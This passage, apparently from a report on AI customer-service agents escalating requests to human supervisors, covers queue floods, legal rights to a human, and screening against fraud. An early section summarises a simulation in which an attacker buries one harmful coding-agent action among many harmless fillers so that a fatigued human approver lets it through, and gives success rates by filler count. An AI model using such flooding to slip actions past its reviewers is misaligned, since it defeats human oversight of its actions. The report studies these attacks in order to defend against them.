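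Research on attacks against such rules has mostly not examined floods of requests. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) considers attackers who alter an input so that the wrong decision-maker receives it. A flood lengthens the queue but leaves the fraudulent request unchanged. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models congestion when people review AI work, mentions strategic attempts to evade review only as a possible extension.

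*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates an attacker flooding a person who approves a coding agent's actions. The attacker hides one harmful action behind many harmless fillers. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, the harmful action got through 40% of the time after 50 fillers. When it escalated 26%, the attack always failed until there were about 100 fillers. By 250 fillers, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

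Escalating nearly everything therefore does not protect against a flood. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the exact numbers mean little, but it is plausible that a reviewer with fewer routine cases takes longer to tire. The better policy in this simulation escalated fewer routine actions from the start, rather than beginning to approve doubtful ones when the queue grew long.

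### Floods of phone lines and contact centres

Attackers have flooded phone lines for years. The FBI's *Telephony Denial of Service Attacks Can Disrupt Emergency Call Center Operations* warns of attackers who keep distraction calls active for as long as possible, which can delay or block legitimate calls. If those calls are to an emergency centre, people may die as a result.

Thieves have also used floods of calls to cover fraud. An older blog post on Finextra describes a Florida doctor whose phone was flooded with calls while thieves emptied the doctor's account. According to the post, some automated alerts about money transfers required only that the system place a call, even if nobody answered. Such an alert gives no protection when the phone is busy.

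The evidence for attacks on companies' own contact centres is weaker. ProSight's *Evolving fraud threats demand a layered contact center defense* describes a hypothetical case in which criminals flood a bank's contact centre with fake callers and AI voice bots while they make unauthorised transactions. Security Magazine reports that call volume rose by 800% at some contact centres early in the pandemic, and that 36% of financial institutions had higher contact-centre fraud losses in 2020 than two years before. The pandemic also changed staff procedures and where people worked, so these figures don't show that long queues caused the losses.

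There appears to be no public case of anyone flooding a queue to make an AI agent grant more requests. The risk follows from how the rule works, and the phone attacks show that criminals can produce the necessary volume.

### Reserved supervisors, separate queues and priority

A company can reserve supervisors for its most dangerous requests. Suppose ten of the 100 hourly escalations are account recoveries, the rest are refunds, and both take the same time to handle on average. The table compares a shared queue, a separate team of two supervisors for account recovery, and a shared team of 12 that always takes account recoveries first.

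| Arrangement | Mean wait, refunds | Mean wait, account recovery | Account recovery during a flood of refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared queue | 81 seconds | 81 seconds | keeps growing |
| Two reserved supervisors | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Priority in a shared team | 88 seconds | 15 seconds | 33 seconds |

Reserving two supervisors lengthens the wait for everyone in normal hours and adds about $123 an hour in waiting costs. An attacker could also use up the small team's spare capacity with ten fake account recoveries an hour, but would need about 110 against a shared team that uses priority. Priority is therefore the better choice unless account recovery requires skills that most supervisors lack.

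Separate queues still help with the escalation rule, even if the same supervisors serve them all. If the agent considers only the account recovery queue when deciding whether to escalate an account recovery, a flood of refund requests can't directly make it less likely to escalate. The company should then avoid sending supervisors to whichever queue is longest, or the flood will take up their time anyway. But Lykouris and Weng recommend combining request types that take similar time to review, because counting many small queues separately underestimates the total congestion.

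### Priority by loss per minute of work

Refund requests also differ among themselves, and a supervisor's time is worth more on some than on others. If the supervisor decides correctly, a review saves the expected loss from the better automatic decision. Its value per minute is

min(pL, (1 − p)G) / handling time in minutes.

At p = 0.10, a six-minute review saves $20 on the $200 refund, or $3.33 a minute, but only $2 on a $20 refund, or $0.33 a minute. Ranking requests by savings per minute puts the $200 refund ahead of 500 small filler requests. However long the queue becomes, the $200 refund waits only until the next supervisor is free, which takes about 30 seconds on average with 12 supervisors.

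Ranking requests has two drawbacks. Honest customers with small requests may never reach a supervisor on a busy day, so the company needs a maximum wait after which a supervisor takes a request regardless of its rank. Attackers can also aim for a high rank by making their fillers large and doubtful, with a p near 0.29 for the example refund. The ranking should use amounts and records that the company can verify, not how serious the requester says the problem is.

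Even with honest inputs, a score for each request is only an approximation. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score based on a task's own circumstances always picks the right question to answer first. In their example, adding a third task reverses the best order of the first two, because one of them has a good chance of finding its answer without the human. Ranking questions by the loss from delay is optimal when only the human can settle them, each answer takes equally long, and the agents have no other work left.

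### Limits per account

A limit on how many open requests an account can have in the human queue is easy to add and stops the simplest floods. It does little against an attacker with hundreds of accounts, so the company may also need to count requests by payment card or delivery address.

Strict limits can hurt honest customers, many of whom come back about the same problem. Instead of turning them away, the company can add each new message to the existing case, which takes up only one place in the queue.

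An impostor could also use up the limit on someone else's account and keep out the real owner. To prevent this, requests from people who have passed independent verification should have a separate allowance.

### Holding a request when no human is free

These measures make a flood harder to mount, but a determined attacker may still fill the queue. Whether the attacker profits then depends on what the agent does when the queue is full. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the AI's answer goes out, and for a contested refund with a low p, that answer is to grant the refund.

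The agent can instead hold the request, tell the customer when to expect a decision, and let a supervisor review it in a quieter hour. Suppose the delay costs $10 if the requester is honest, and the later review costs $3. For the refund with p = 0.10, the expected costs are:

- $46 for asking a supervisor now
- $20 for granting the refund
- $72 for refusing it
- $12 for holding it, which is 0.9 × $10 + $3

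With these figures, holding a request is cheaper than granting it when p is above 0.062, and cheaper than refusing it when p is below about 0.96. The company therefore reviews almost the same requests as it would in a quiet hour, but later. An attacker can no longer get an automatic refund by filling the queue.

The attacker can still cause disruption. Reviewing 500 fillers at six minutes each would take supervisors 50 hours, or $1,500 in wages at $30 an hour. Closing obvious duplicates together would reduce this, but honest customers would still wait longer. That may satisfy someone who wants only to damage the company, but a thief has little reason to pay for a flood that produces no refunds.

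Holding works badly when the customer needs an answer soon. If a passenger's flight leaves in an hour, a decision tomorrow is the same as a refusal. With a delay cost of $80, holding the example request would cost $75, and granting it would be much cheaper. For an account recovery with the same p and L = $5,000, the expected loss from granting is $500, so the agent should hold the request even though the delay may hurt an honest owner. This is a good reason to keep priority access to supervisors for people locked out of their accounts.

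The company often needs to hold only part of a request. In the tablet case, the agent could accept the return immediately and let a supervisor decide whether to refund the $989.70 to the Mastercard or to a replacement gift card.

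## Customers who ask for a human: rights, abuse and limits

The escalation band covers only escalations that the AI agent starts. Customers can also ask for a person, and some now have a legal right to one. In the tablet case, a shopper who is told that the refund can't go to the Mastercard might reply, "Let me talk to someone." Any of the four people who might be typing could send that message, so the company learns almost nothing from it about which one it is dealing with.

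### Ways to respond

The company can connect customers to a human as soon as they ask. This suits honest customers with unusual problems, but it uses the most staff time, because some people will ask a human for things the agent could have done in a minute. It also lets an attacker skip the agent without inventing a story.

The agent can try once more before handing the customer to a person. In the earlier gatekeeper example, where a failed attempt cost $5 in annoyance, trying first made sense if it worked more than 40% of the time. A customer who has already asked for a person will probably find a failure more annoying. If that annoyance costs $10, the attempt has to work 55% of the time, and it is less likely to work because the agent has often failed once already. The agent can avoid most of this annoyance by putting the customer in the queue first and trying again during the wait. Trying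 again also gives an attacker another chance to persuade the agent, as any longer conversation does.

Asking customers why they want a human helps the company choose the right supervisor and lets that supervisor prepare. Some honest customers will explain their problem badly and reach the wrong supervisor. Attackers will give whatever reason gets them to the fastest or most generous team, so the answer should affect who takes the case but not which checks apply.

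Requiring customers to log in before they can ask for a human stops floods of anonymous requests and lets the company limit requests per account. It doesn't stop an impostor with a stolen password, and it shuts out people who have lost access to their accounts, who may need a human more than anyone. A company that requires a login therefore needs a separate way for locked-out customers to reach a human, with its own identity checks.

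A callback saves the customer from waiting, although someone at work may miss the call. It also provides independent verification if the company calls a number it has had on file for a long time, but not if the requester has just typed in the number. Attackers can book callbacks in bulk with almost no effort, so each account should have only one open booking.

### The law in December 2026

The table summarises the main European and American measures. A company may fall under several of them at once.

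| Measure | Who must comply | What the customer can get | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Firms selling financial services at a distance through online tools | A person before the contract, and afterwards in justified cases | No fixed number of minutes | Applies from 19 June 2026, through national laws |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations under EU data protection law that make significant decisions by automated means alone | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Normally one month | Applies since May 2018 |
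| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Basic services and large companies | A person, at any point in the conversation | Three minutes for 95% of requests | In force, with a period for companies to adapt |
| California, AB 1609 | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | A person or an appointment | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| US Keep Call Centers in America Act | Businesses that serve US consumers | A person located in the US | Immediately | A bill, not a law |

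The EU's new right to ask for a human is narrower than its publicity suggests. *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) covers only financial services. According to a European Parliament summary, the right is meant to help consumers who deal with a chatbot or an automated adviser better understand how a contract would affect their finances. According to Lexgo, a legal news site, the right continues after the contract is signed only where the customer can justify it. It may therefore not help a bank customer disputing a payment, who has already signed.

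Irish coverage in July 2026 made the right sound broader. Wilson (2026) wrote in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* that shoppers would "soon" have this right. The article appeared about two weeks after the right was supposed to apply. A directive works through each country's own legislation, so a customer's position depends on whether their country has passed that legislation.

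Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. Closing an account that somebody's income depends on would probably count as a significant effect, but refusing a $20 refund probably would not.

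A supervisor who approves whatever the agent recommends might not satisfy Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an agent's estimate of p could count as the decision if supervisors nearly always follow it.

Spain's rules are the strictest of the four that are already law. Its Law 10/2025 (BOE, 2025) covers suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and passenger transport. It also covers other companies, including foreign ones, that sell to consumers and have at least 250 employees, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies follow the rules for their own sectors first.

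In Spain, a customer talking to a bot must be able to ask for a person at any point, so the company can't make them try again or give a reason first. Anyone dissatisfied with the first person can ask for a more senior one in the same conversation. If the company can't arrange this within three minutes, it may contact the customer later, but must do so on the same working day. It may not disconnect customers because the wait has become too long, and it has the burden of proving that it complied.

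The law took effect on 28 December 2025. According to KPMG (2026), companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, although the law's preamble mentions a period of only six months, which would have ended in June 2026.

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that it applies from 1 January. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the law's main requirement is that, during business hours, companies must make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes if they ask for one, or schedule an appointment within one business day. Companies must also disclose when a customer is talking to a chatbot.

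The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in June. Only public prosecutors could enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company acted in good faith if it used "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply, so one that occasionally missed the 15-minute limit would probably not be penalized. The June version also excluded services that offer a free option, so the owner of a hijacked Instagram account would have had no right to reach a person.

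There is no equivalent federal law. A US Senate bill, the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, would require businesses to disclose their use of AI and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. The California committee noted in June 2026 that federal efforts had not yet succeeded.

### What the time limits mean for staffing

With 12 supervisors and 100 escalations an hour, the illustrative company would answer 99.7% of requests within California's 15-minute limit, according to the Erlang C formula. At 115 escalations an hour, about 24% would take longer, and the company would have to offer those customers appointments.

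Spain's limit is much harder to meet. The same 12 supervisors would answer only 83% of the 100 requests within three minutes, and 13 would answer just under 94%. The company would need 14, one more than the number that minimised the combined cost of staff and waiting. The extra supervisor would be affordable at $30 an hour. If "immediately" in the federal bill meant no wait at all, complying would be expensive, because the company would need 19 supervisors to answer 99% of requests without a wait.

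These figures assume the number of requests stays the same after customers learn about the right. If customers asked for a person in a quarter of the company's 1,000 hourly contacts, the company would need about 30 supervisors.

### A right to a conversation

None of these laws gives customers a right to have the request granted. Spain's law clearly provides for refusals, because it forbids generic replies and requires the company to give precise and complete reasons for refusing and explain how to take the dispute to an outside body.

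The deadline for answering is also separate from the deadline for deciding. A Spanish company must connect the customer to a person within minutes, but it generally has up to 15 working days to resolve a complaint, or five days for complaints about billing or undue charges. If a complaint is incomplete, the company must give the customer at least ten working days to complete it, and the time for resolving it starts only then. In the tablet case, a supervisor could speak to the customer right away, ask for the gift card's number and decide after checking it.

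This separation matters because an attacker has the same guaranteed route to a person as everyone else. Without it, the agent's refusal of a highly suspicious request is final. For the illustrative refund at p = 0.95, refusal has an expected cost of $4 because one requester in 20 is honest. If the requester can always ask for a human, and supervisors grant 10% of the illegitimate requests they see, the expected cost is $29, made up of $10 for the review and $19 for wrongful grants.

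The right to a human effectively removes the upper edge of the escalation band. For account recovery with L = $5,000, the expected cost at p = 0.95 rises from $4 to $485. Reducing the supervisors' error rate from 10% to 1% would lower it to about $58. A company that must let everyone reach a person therefore gains a lot from giving that person good checks.

The simplest precaution is for human supervisors to follow the same fixed rules as the AI agent. If changing a login address requires independent verification in the chat, it should also require verification after the customer asks for a person. Asking for a supervisor doesn't prove a customer's identity, so the supervisor should start the identity check from the beginning unless the company's own systems show that the customer has already passed one.

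The same applies to claims that bring faster or more accessible service. Spain's law gives older and disabled customers priority on the phone, and for accessibility purposes it presumes customers are vulnerable if they say so. This is sensible because demanding proof would exclude people who need help. Some attackers will make the same claim, but they gain little if it affects only how quickly and in what form they receive service.

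A guaranteed route to a human also makes the queue easier to flood. An agent can raise its threshold for starting escalations when the queue is long, but it can't turn away customers who exercise a legal right. California's appointments help somewhat. The June version also excused failures caused by unforeseen circumstances beyond a company's control, which might include a large attack.

### The dispute over friction

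Companies object more to deadlines for providing human help than to the help itself. In April 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce and ten other industry groups wrote to legislators to oppose an earlier version of AB 1609, which would have limited each hold to five minutes and total hold time to ten (CalChamber, 2026). The groups argued that staff would hurry and make mistakes, and that companies should be free to let a chatbot try first. They also pointed out that a phone call is often a poor way to verify identity, because the customer may need to upload documents.

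Their best example is a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. The company has to confirm the death, the caller's identity and the caller's legal authority, and rushing these checks invites fraud. The example is a good argument against deciding quickly or keeping the caller on the line during the checks, but a weak one against answering quickly, because the employee can explain which documents are needed, end the call and decide next week.

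The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) also objected that the bill was too rigid. The bill then required companies to connect a customer to a person within five minutes, a limit the illustrative company would miss for about 8% of requests even in a normal hour. The change to 15 minutes or an appointment addressed much of this objection.

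The case against filtering is that it stops people with valid claims. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) warned that endless automated replies especially harm people with urgent or sensitive problems, including disputed transactions and debts. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, argues that most large firms do not run customer service to serve customers. That is too sweeping about motives, but a company can filter too much without bad motives, because it saves money on each person who gives up and its records may show the case as resolved.

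Some of the evidence about what customers want comes from interested parties. The Senate committee quotes a survey of 594 consumers, described in Forbes by someone at the company that ran it. In the survey, 81% preferred waiting at least a minute for a person to getting an AI assistant immediately, but only 16% of that group said they would wait 11 minutes or more. California's 15-minute limit is therefore longer than most of them said they would wait. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is a union with an interest in keeping human jobs.

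The dispute depends partly on what share of the people who give up had valid claims, which companies could measure. In the refund example, each person who gives up saves the company $10 of supervisor time and waiting, but costs it $80 if the claim was valid. Leaving attackers aside, a barrier therefore saves the company money only if fewer than one in eight of the people it drives away had valid claims. If the company also counts the $200 that the customer loses, the limit falls to one in 28. In an overloaded hour, when an escalation costs $46, the company could save money even if more than half of those people had valid claims, so understaffing can make a harmful barrier look profitable.

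A company could find the true share by contacting a random sample of people who gave up and having a supervisor decide their cases. Including attackers would probably not make filtering look much better, since they are less likely than honest customers to give up.

### When a customer's AI agent does the asking

Making a human inconvenient to reach deters only customers who mind the inconvenience. Since 2020, Google has offered a phone feature that waits on hold and alerts the user when a person answers. A personal AI agent can also write the complaint, argue with the company's agent and ask for a human after every refusal.

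Such software could lengthen the human queue in two ways. First, people could pursue claims that previously weren't worth an hour of their time. If only another 2% of the illustrative company's contacts became requests for a human, escalations would rise from 100 to 120 an hour, the most that 12 supervisors can handle. Many of these added requests could be valid claims for small amounts, so more disputes would not necessarily mean more fraud.

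Second, AI agents can stay in the queue however long the wait is. At 115 escalations an hour, the company's mean wait was about 100 seconds instead of ten minutes only because some customers left. If customers had AI agents wait for them, the mean wait would move back towards ten minutes. Those customers would hardly notice, but anyone still waiting in person would wait several minutes longer.

The new laws don't clearly settle whether a company must treat a request from software as a request from the customer. The June version of AB 1609 defined a customer as a "natural person" living in California, and Spain's law defines customers as consumers who have bought something, signed a contract or received a personal offer. Neither definition mentions software acting for a customer. Refusing all requests from software would be risky for the company and unfair to people who use it because they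 find phone calls or forms difficult.

A better approach is to ask the account holder to confirm the request through a contact address already on file. This checks that the customer's agent has permission to act and ties the request to one account, so the company can limit open cases per account. Meanwhile, the company's agent can keep working on the problem with the customer's agent, since another failed attempt won't frustrate a person. A supervisor can join once the account holder wants to speak to a human.

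## Attackers who learn the rule: screening as a game

The escalation band takes p, the probability that a request is illegitimate, as given. But attackers can change p, because they can see how the company treats other people before deciding whether to make a request and what it should look like. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 refund requests in a safe-looking group are illegitimate. At p = 0.02, the agent grants all 1,000. If 40 more attackers learn to make their requests look like these, p rises to 60/1,040, or about 0.058. The lower edge of the band is 0.05 for the illustrative refund, so the agent should now ask a human about every request in the group, including the 980 honest ones.

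Researchers who study airports, borders and visa offices have modelled this kind of adaptation together with the queues that checks create.

### A checkpoint with two stages

Song and Zhuang (2015), in *Two-stage security screening strategies in the face of strategic applicants*, describe an authority that announces how often it will check people. Honest applicants and adversaries see this policy and decide whether to apply. The process then runs as follows:

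- The authority checks some applicants and lets the rest straight through.
- This check labels each person "good" or "bad", sometimes wrongly.
- The authority checks some of the labelled people again, and can do so more often for those labelled bad.
- It rejects only people who fail the second check. Someone labelled bad who escapes the second check gets in.

The first check has one queue, and the second stage has a separate queue for each label. The table shows the payoffs in the paper's main example. Anyone who stays away gets zero.

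| | Applicant admitted | Applicant rejected | Each unit of waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicant | +10 | 0 | −50 |
| Adversary | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Authority, if the applicant is honest | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Authority, if the applicant is an adversary | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of catching an adversary who applies is

q = s × (e × g + (1 − e) × b) × (1 − f).

Here s is the share of applicants who get a first check, g and b are the shares of "good" and "bad" people who get a second check, and e and f are the probabilities that the first and second checks mistake an adversary for an honest person.

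Song and Zhuang prove that adversaries apply only if q is below their gain divided by the sum of their gain and their penalty. In the example, this threshold is 1/2. All adversaries in the model are alike, so either all apply or none do. Honest people apply less often when checks are more frequent or waiting is more burdensome, and more often when the authority works faster. The authority never needs to raise q above the threshold, because further checks would deter nobody and lengthen the queues.

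In the example, up to 120 honest people and 10 adversaries can apply in each period. Each check mistakes 12.5% of honest people for adversaries and 5% of adversaries for honest people. According to the formula, the authority can deter all adversaries by checking 55% of applicants and rechecking everyone labelled as an adversary. About 7% of honest applicants then face a second check, and fewer than 1% are rejected. If the authority ignored the labels, it would have to check 53% of honest applicants twice to achieve the same deterrence.

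Even so, solving the model's equations for this case shows that the policy keeps about 29% of honest people away, nearly all because of the wait. The first check can handle only 50 people per period, and 55% of 120 people is 66. The authority accepts losing them because its payoff is about 84, compared with 20 if it checked nobody.

Song and Zhuang assume that adversaries are patient, so delay deters only honest people. A company that leaves its queue for a human long to discourage cheats is assuming that cheats are impatient, which is hard to defend when software can do the waiting.

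The paper's numerical results also show that checking slightly too little can be the worst policy. As checks increase from zero, honest people apply less, while adversaries keep applying and lengthen the queue. Once q reaches the threshold, the adversaries leave and some honest people return. Using the labels helps the authority most when admitting an adversary is very harmful. The paper contradicts itself on how to divide staff at the second stage. Its results give at least 80% of capacity to people labelled good, but its abstract gives most of it to those labelled bad.

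### The deterrence condition

The same reasoning applies to a refund. If a successful attacker gains r, an attacker who fails pays a penalty d, and the chance of getting caught is q, then an attempt is not worth making when

r(1 − q) − dq ≤ 0, which is the same as q ≥ r/(r + d).

If r = $200 and d = $20, the company must catch at least 91% of attempts. With no penalty, it must catch all of them.

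Supervisors who wrongly grant 10% of the illegitimate requests they review can refuse at most 90% of them, which is short of 91% even if they review every request. A penalty of just over $22 would make 90% sufficient. If they reviewed only half of the requests, q would be 0.45 and the penalty would have to be about $244.

Companies have few penalties of that size. Refusing a false claim leaves the attacker no worse off. Closing the account hurts an opportunist who has used it for years, but if an impostor made the request, closing the account punishes the real owner.

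Supervisors also penalise some honest customers by mistake. Suppose five of a hundred requests come from attackers, and supervisors catch 90% of these but wrongly accuse 5% of the honest customers. They would then penalise more honest customers (4.75) than attackers (4.5), so a company should require stronger proof for a penalty than for a refusal.

The company can also make each attempt more expensive. If it catches 95% of attempts but doesn't penalize them, an attempt on a $200 refund is worth $10 on average, so any added expense above $10 makes the attempt unprofitable. Needing a new payment card for every claim might cost the attacker that much, but writing another message does not.

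### Borders and service desks

The two-stage model extends a simpler one from Wang and Zhuang's *Balancing congestion and security in the presence of strategic applicants* (2011), in which the authority has a single check with one queue. Wang and Zhuang solved the case in which everyone faces the same probability of a check, and used numerical examples for policies that treat people differently. They also discussed attackers who do lose something by waiting. Human fraudsters lose working time while on hold, so delay may deter some of them a little.

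Zhang, Luh and Wang (2011), in *Modeling Security-Check Queues*, studied crossings between the US and Canada, where every traveller sees one inspector and some go on to another. They showed that the expected cost of waiting is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the share sent on, which makes it possible to calculate the best share. At some staffing levels the goals of security and short waits align, at others they conflict, and at others the security goal is out of reach. Travellers in this model do not adapt to the policy, so a company could use the method to plan for honest demand but not to predict what attackers will do.

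Border results are hard to transfer for several reasons. A border officer can detain someone or refuse entry for years, whereas the penalty a company can impose is often close to zero. Travellers appear in person with a passport, so they can't easily try 20 times in a week under different names. A wrongly admitted terrorist can kill people, but a wrongly granted $200 refund costs the company about $200, so it can reasonably accept some fraud when preventing it would cost more.

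Honest people at borders also tolerate much longer waits than service customers do. Many service customers leave within minutes, whereas Song and Zhuang cite a US government estimate that security clearance for a visa took 67 days on average. In *Security Screening Queues with Impatient Applicants*, Pala and Zhuang (2017) extended this kind of model to include applicants who give up, and surveyed people online about US visa applications. They found that authorities may do better by planning for applicants to give up, depending on the applicants' characteristics.

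The incentives also differ, because the authority in these models loses something whenever an honest person stays away, while a company may save money when an honest customer gives up. To use a screening model properly, the company would have to count that customer as a loss, for example at the $80 used for a wrongful refusal.

*Modeling Precheck Parallel Screening Process in the Face of Strategic Applicants* analyses the fast lane that airports also offer to passengers they consider low-risk. A company does something similar when it automatically refunds customers with a good record. This is sensible for small amounts, but it makes those customers' accounts more attractive to impostors. The fast lane should therefore cover refunds to the original payment method but exclude changes to login details.

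### Repeated attempts

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. With no penalty for failure, the attacker can keep trying. A $20 penalty for each failed attempt would make this unprofitable, because the attacker would fail 19 times on average before succeeding and pay $380 to obtain $200.

The 64% figure is correct only if each attempt is independent, which is realistic for an AI agent that starts every conversation with no record of earlier ones. If the agent instead sees the earlier refusal and reopens the case only for new evidence, such as the missing gift card's number, 20 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. Remembering the refusal can therefore protect the company better than limiting attempts, because even three independent attempts would give the attacker a 14% chance of success.

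The memory has to cover every channel. Someone who tries five times each by chat, email, phone and app has made 20 attempts, but the staff of each channel see only five. The memory also has to cover every account. A refund needs a destination, so linking requests by bank account or delivery address can reveal that 20 accounts belong to one person. Flatmates or family members may share these details too, so a match justifies a supervisor's review but not a refusal.

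A repeated request is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose 90% of attackers return after a refusal, and 43% of honest customers do, the same as the share of Taobao chats that led to another contact. If p was 0.05 before the return, it rises only to about 0.10.

If decisions last, wrongful refusals last too, so an honest customer needs a way to appeal, preferably to a supervisor who did not make the original decision. Each appeal gives an attacker another attempt, but one appeal to a person who can see the whole history is much safer than 20 new conversations.

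### Published and secret rules

Companies usually keep their fraud rules secret. The research gives less support for this than one might expect.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers people who don't know a decision rule, such as the one behind a credit score, and try to work it out to get a better result. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error when the rule is secret, and gives a condition under which this extra error is always positive, so publishing the rule is the better policy.

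Secrecy can increase errors. A company that publishes its rule can predict what people will change in response and design the rule accordingly, but people who have to guess the rule change different things. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) analyses people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In this model, hiding the rule multiplies the guaranteed limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor that can grow as people give more weight to old rules.

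*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about rules chosen at random. Telling people which rule was chosen can help the decision-maker, because the two sides' interests partly agree. Honest customers and the company both want owed refunds to be paid, but impostors' interests hardly agree with the company's. These results therefore support publishing what evidence a refund requires more than publishing a list of fraud signals.

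Secret signals may not stay secret for long. Using a dataset on credit card fraud, Geary and Gouk (2025) simulated people who share the outcomes of their applications in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*. At first, a secret fixed rule did at least as well as a published random one. Within 100 shared outcomes, people had identified the fixed rule and it did worse than the random one, even though 5% of the reports were false. The Telegram channels that spread word of the weakness in Meta's assistant show how attackers can share such information.

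A company should keep its signals confidential but choose rules that would still work if everyone knew them. For example, it should require confirmation through a contact address on file rather than trust anyone who mentions the right order number.

### Why random checks can work

Geary and Gouk instead propose publishing several rules and choosing one at random for each decision. Suppose a company has two ways of checking a $200 claim, and faking the evidence for either costs an attacker the same amount. If the company always uses the same check, faking is profitable whenever it costs less than $200.

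If the company picks one of the two checks at random, an attacker who fakes evidence for only one has a 50% chance of success, worth $100 on average. Faking evidence for both guarantees success but costs twice as much. Both options are unprofitable once each fake costs more than $100, so random selection deters attackers whose cost is between $100 and $200 per fake. Always using both checks would deter the same attackers but require twice as many checks.

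In experiments, choosing randomly between two rules likewise raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on card fraud, 8 on consumer credit and 15 on house prices, but only when faking was neither very easy nor very hard. Using more than two rules added little.

An attacker who has prepared for one check could undo this benefit by resubmitting the claim until that check came up. The company should therefore make the random choice once per claim and keep it, even if the customer comes back through another channel.

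Random selection can also seem unfair, since two customers with the same claim may face different checks. Geary and Gouk acknowledge this objection and reply that a strict fixed rule also rejects some honest people. The unfairness is easier to accept if chance decides only which evidence the customer must provide, but much harder to defend if some honest customers cannot pass one of the checks.

### Reviewing safe-looking requests

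Requests below the escalation band's lower edge never go to a human, so an attacker whose request falls there has no chance of getting caught. A company can change this by also reviewing a random sample of those requests.

Random review alone is a weak deterrent. If supervisors review 10% of safe-looking requests and recognise 90% of the illegitimate ones, they catch 9% of attackers. By the deterrence condition, the penalty for a $200 claim would have to be about $2,022. An attacker who keeps making $200 claims would collect the same amount, on average, before getting caught. Random review can therefore deter repeat offenders if the company can recover all their past refunds, but it doesn't deter those who use a new account for every claim.

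It would also take a lot of supervisors' time. The illustrative company's agent settles 900 contacts an hour without a human, so reviewing 10% of them would add 90 reviews to the 100 escalations, while reviewing 1% would add nine. Supervisors can do these reviews in quiet hours, since nobody has to wait for the result unless the company holds the refund.

The stronger reason for random review is that it measures p where the company would otherwise be guessing. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes letting software decide a range of cases only if random audits support it, while analysts keep the rest. Only audits with known results count. Evidence of fraud can take weeks to arrive, so a recent month may have few confirmed cases only because its results are not in yet.

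### Claims just below a limit

A fixed review limit attracts fraudulent claims just below it. If supervisors review every refund request of $200 or more and none below that, a cheat who knows the rule will ask for $199.

Making review more likely as the amount rises removes the incentive. The table shows how often supervisors must review claims of each size so that a cheat expects to gain $50 whatever the amount, assuming that supervisors catch 90% of the false claims they review and that the penalty is $20.

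| Amount claimed | Share to review | Chance of catching a false claim | Expected gain from a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0% | 0% | $50 |
| $100 | 46% | 42% | $50 |
| $150 | 65% | 59% | $50 |
| $200 | 76% | 68% | $50 |

The company can publish this schedule without helping anyone choose an amount. Like any limit on refunds, it should apply to the total that all linked accounts claim over several months.

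Reviewing nearly half of all $100 claims is worthwhile only if many people would otherwise exploit them. At $10 per review, this costs an average of $4.60 per claim, which is more than the expected loss from granting every claim unless p is above about 0.05. A company that sees no bunching of claims just below its limit may not need such a schedule. If it does see bunching, it should first check for an innocent cause, such as a popular product that costs $199.

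### A wider band when people can fake signals

Sending doubtful cases to a human can itself discourage faking. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models software that approves applicants, refuses them or declines to decide, when applicants can make themselves look better without actually improving.

In the main example, applicants' true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above zero deserve approval. Suppose faking is worthwhile only if it raises the visible score by no more than one point. If the software approves everyone whose visible score is at least zero, all applicants between −1 and 0, a quarter of the total, fake their way in.

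If the software instead declines to decide on scores between −1 and 1, undeserving applicants would have to raise their scores to 1 to be accepted, which is too far. They stop faking, and those who score between −1 and 0 go to review. If a review is a fifth as bad as a wrong decision, the average loss per applicant falls from 0.25 to 0.05 of a wrong decision.

Deserving applicants between 0 and 1 now exaggerate to exactly 1 to avoid the review. A wide band could similarly lead honest customers to make their stories neater than the truth.

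Alkarmi and colleagues prove more generally that having the option to decline, if used optimally, never makes the decision-maker worse off, and that someone who expects faking should decline at least as often as someone who doesn't. When faking is very easy, though, declining brings no benefit.

Applicants in the model gain nothing from a review, but a cheat who reaches a supervisor may still get the money, so the deterrent would be weaker in customer service. Some signals are also much harder to fake than others. Anyone can rewrite a chat message for free, but building up two years of genuine purchases is expensive. Widening the band is therefore more likely to discourage faking if the agent bases p on records rather than on how convincing the customer sounds.

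### Dividing a few reviewers among many alerts

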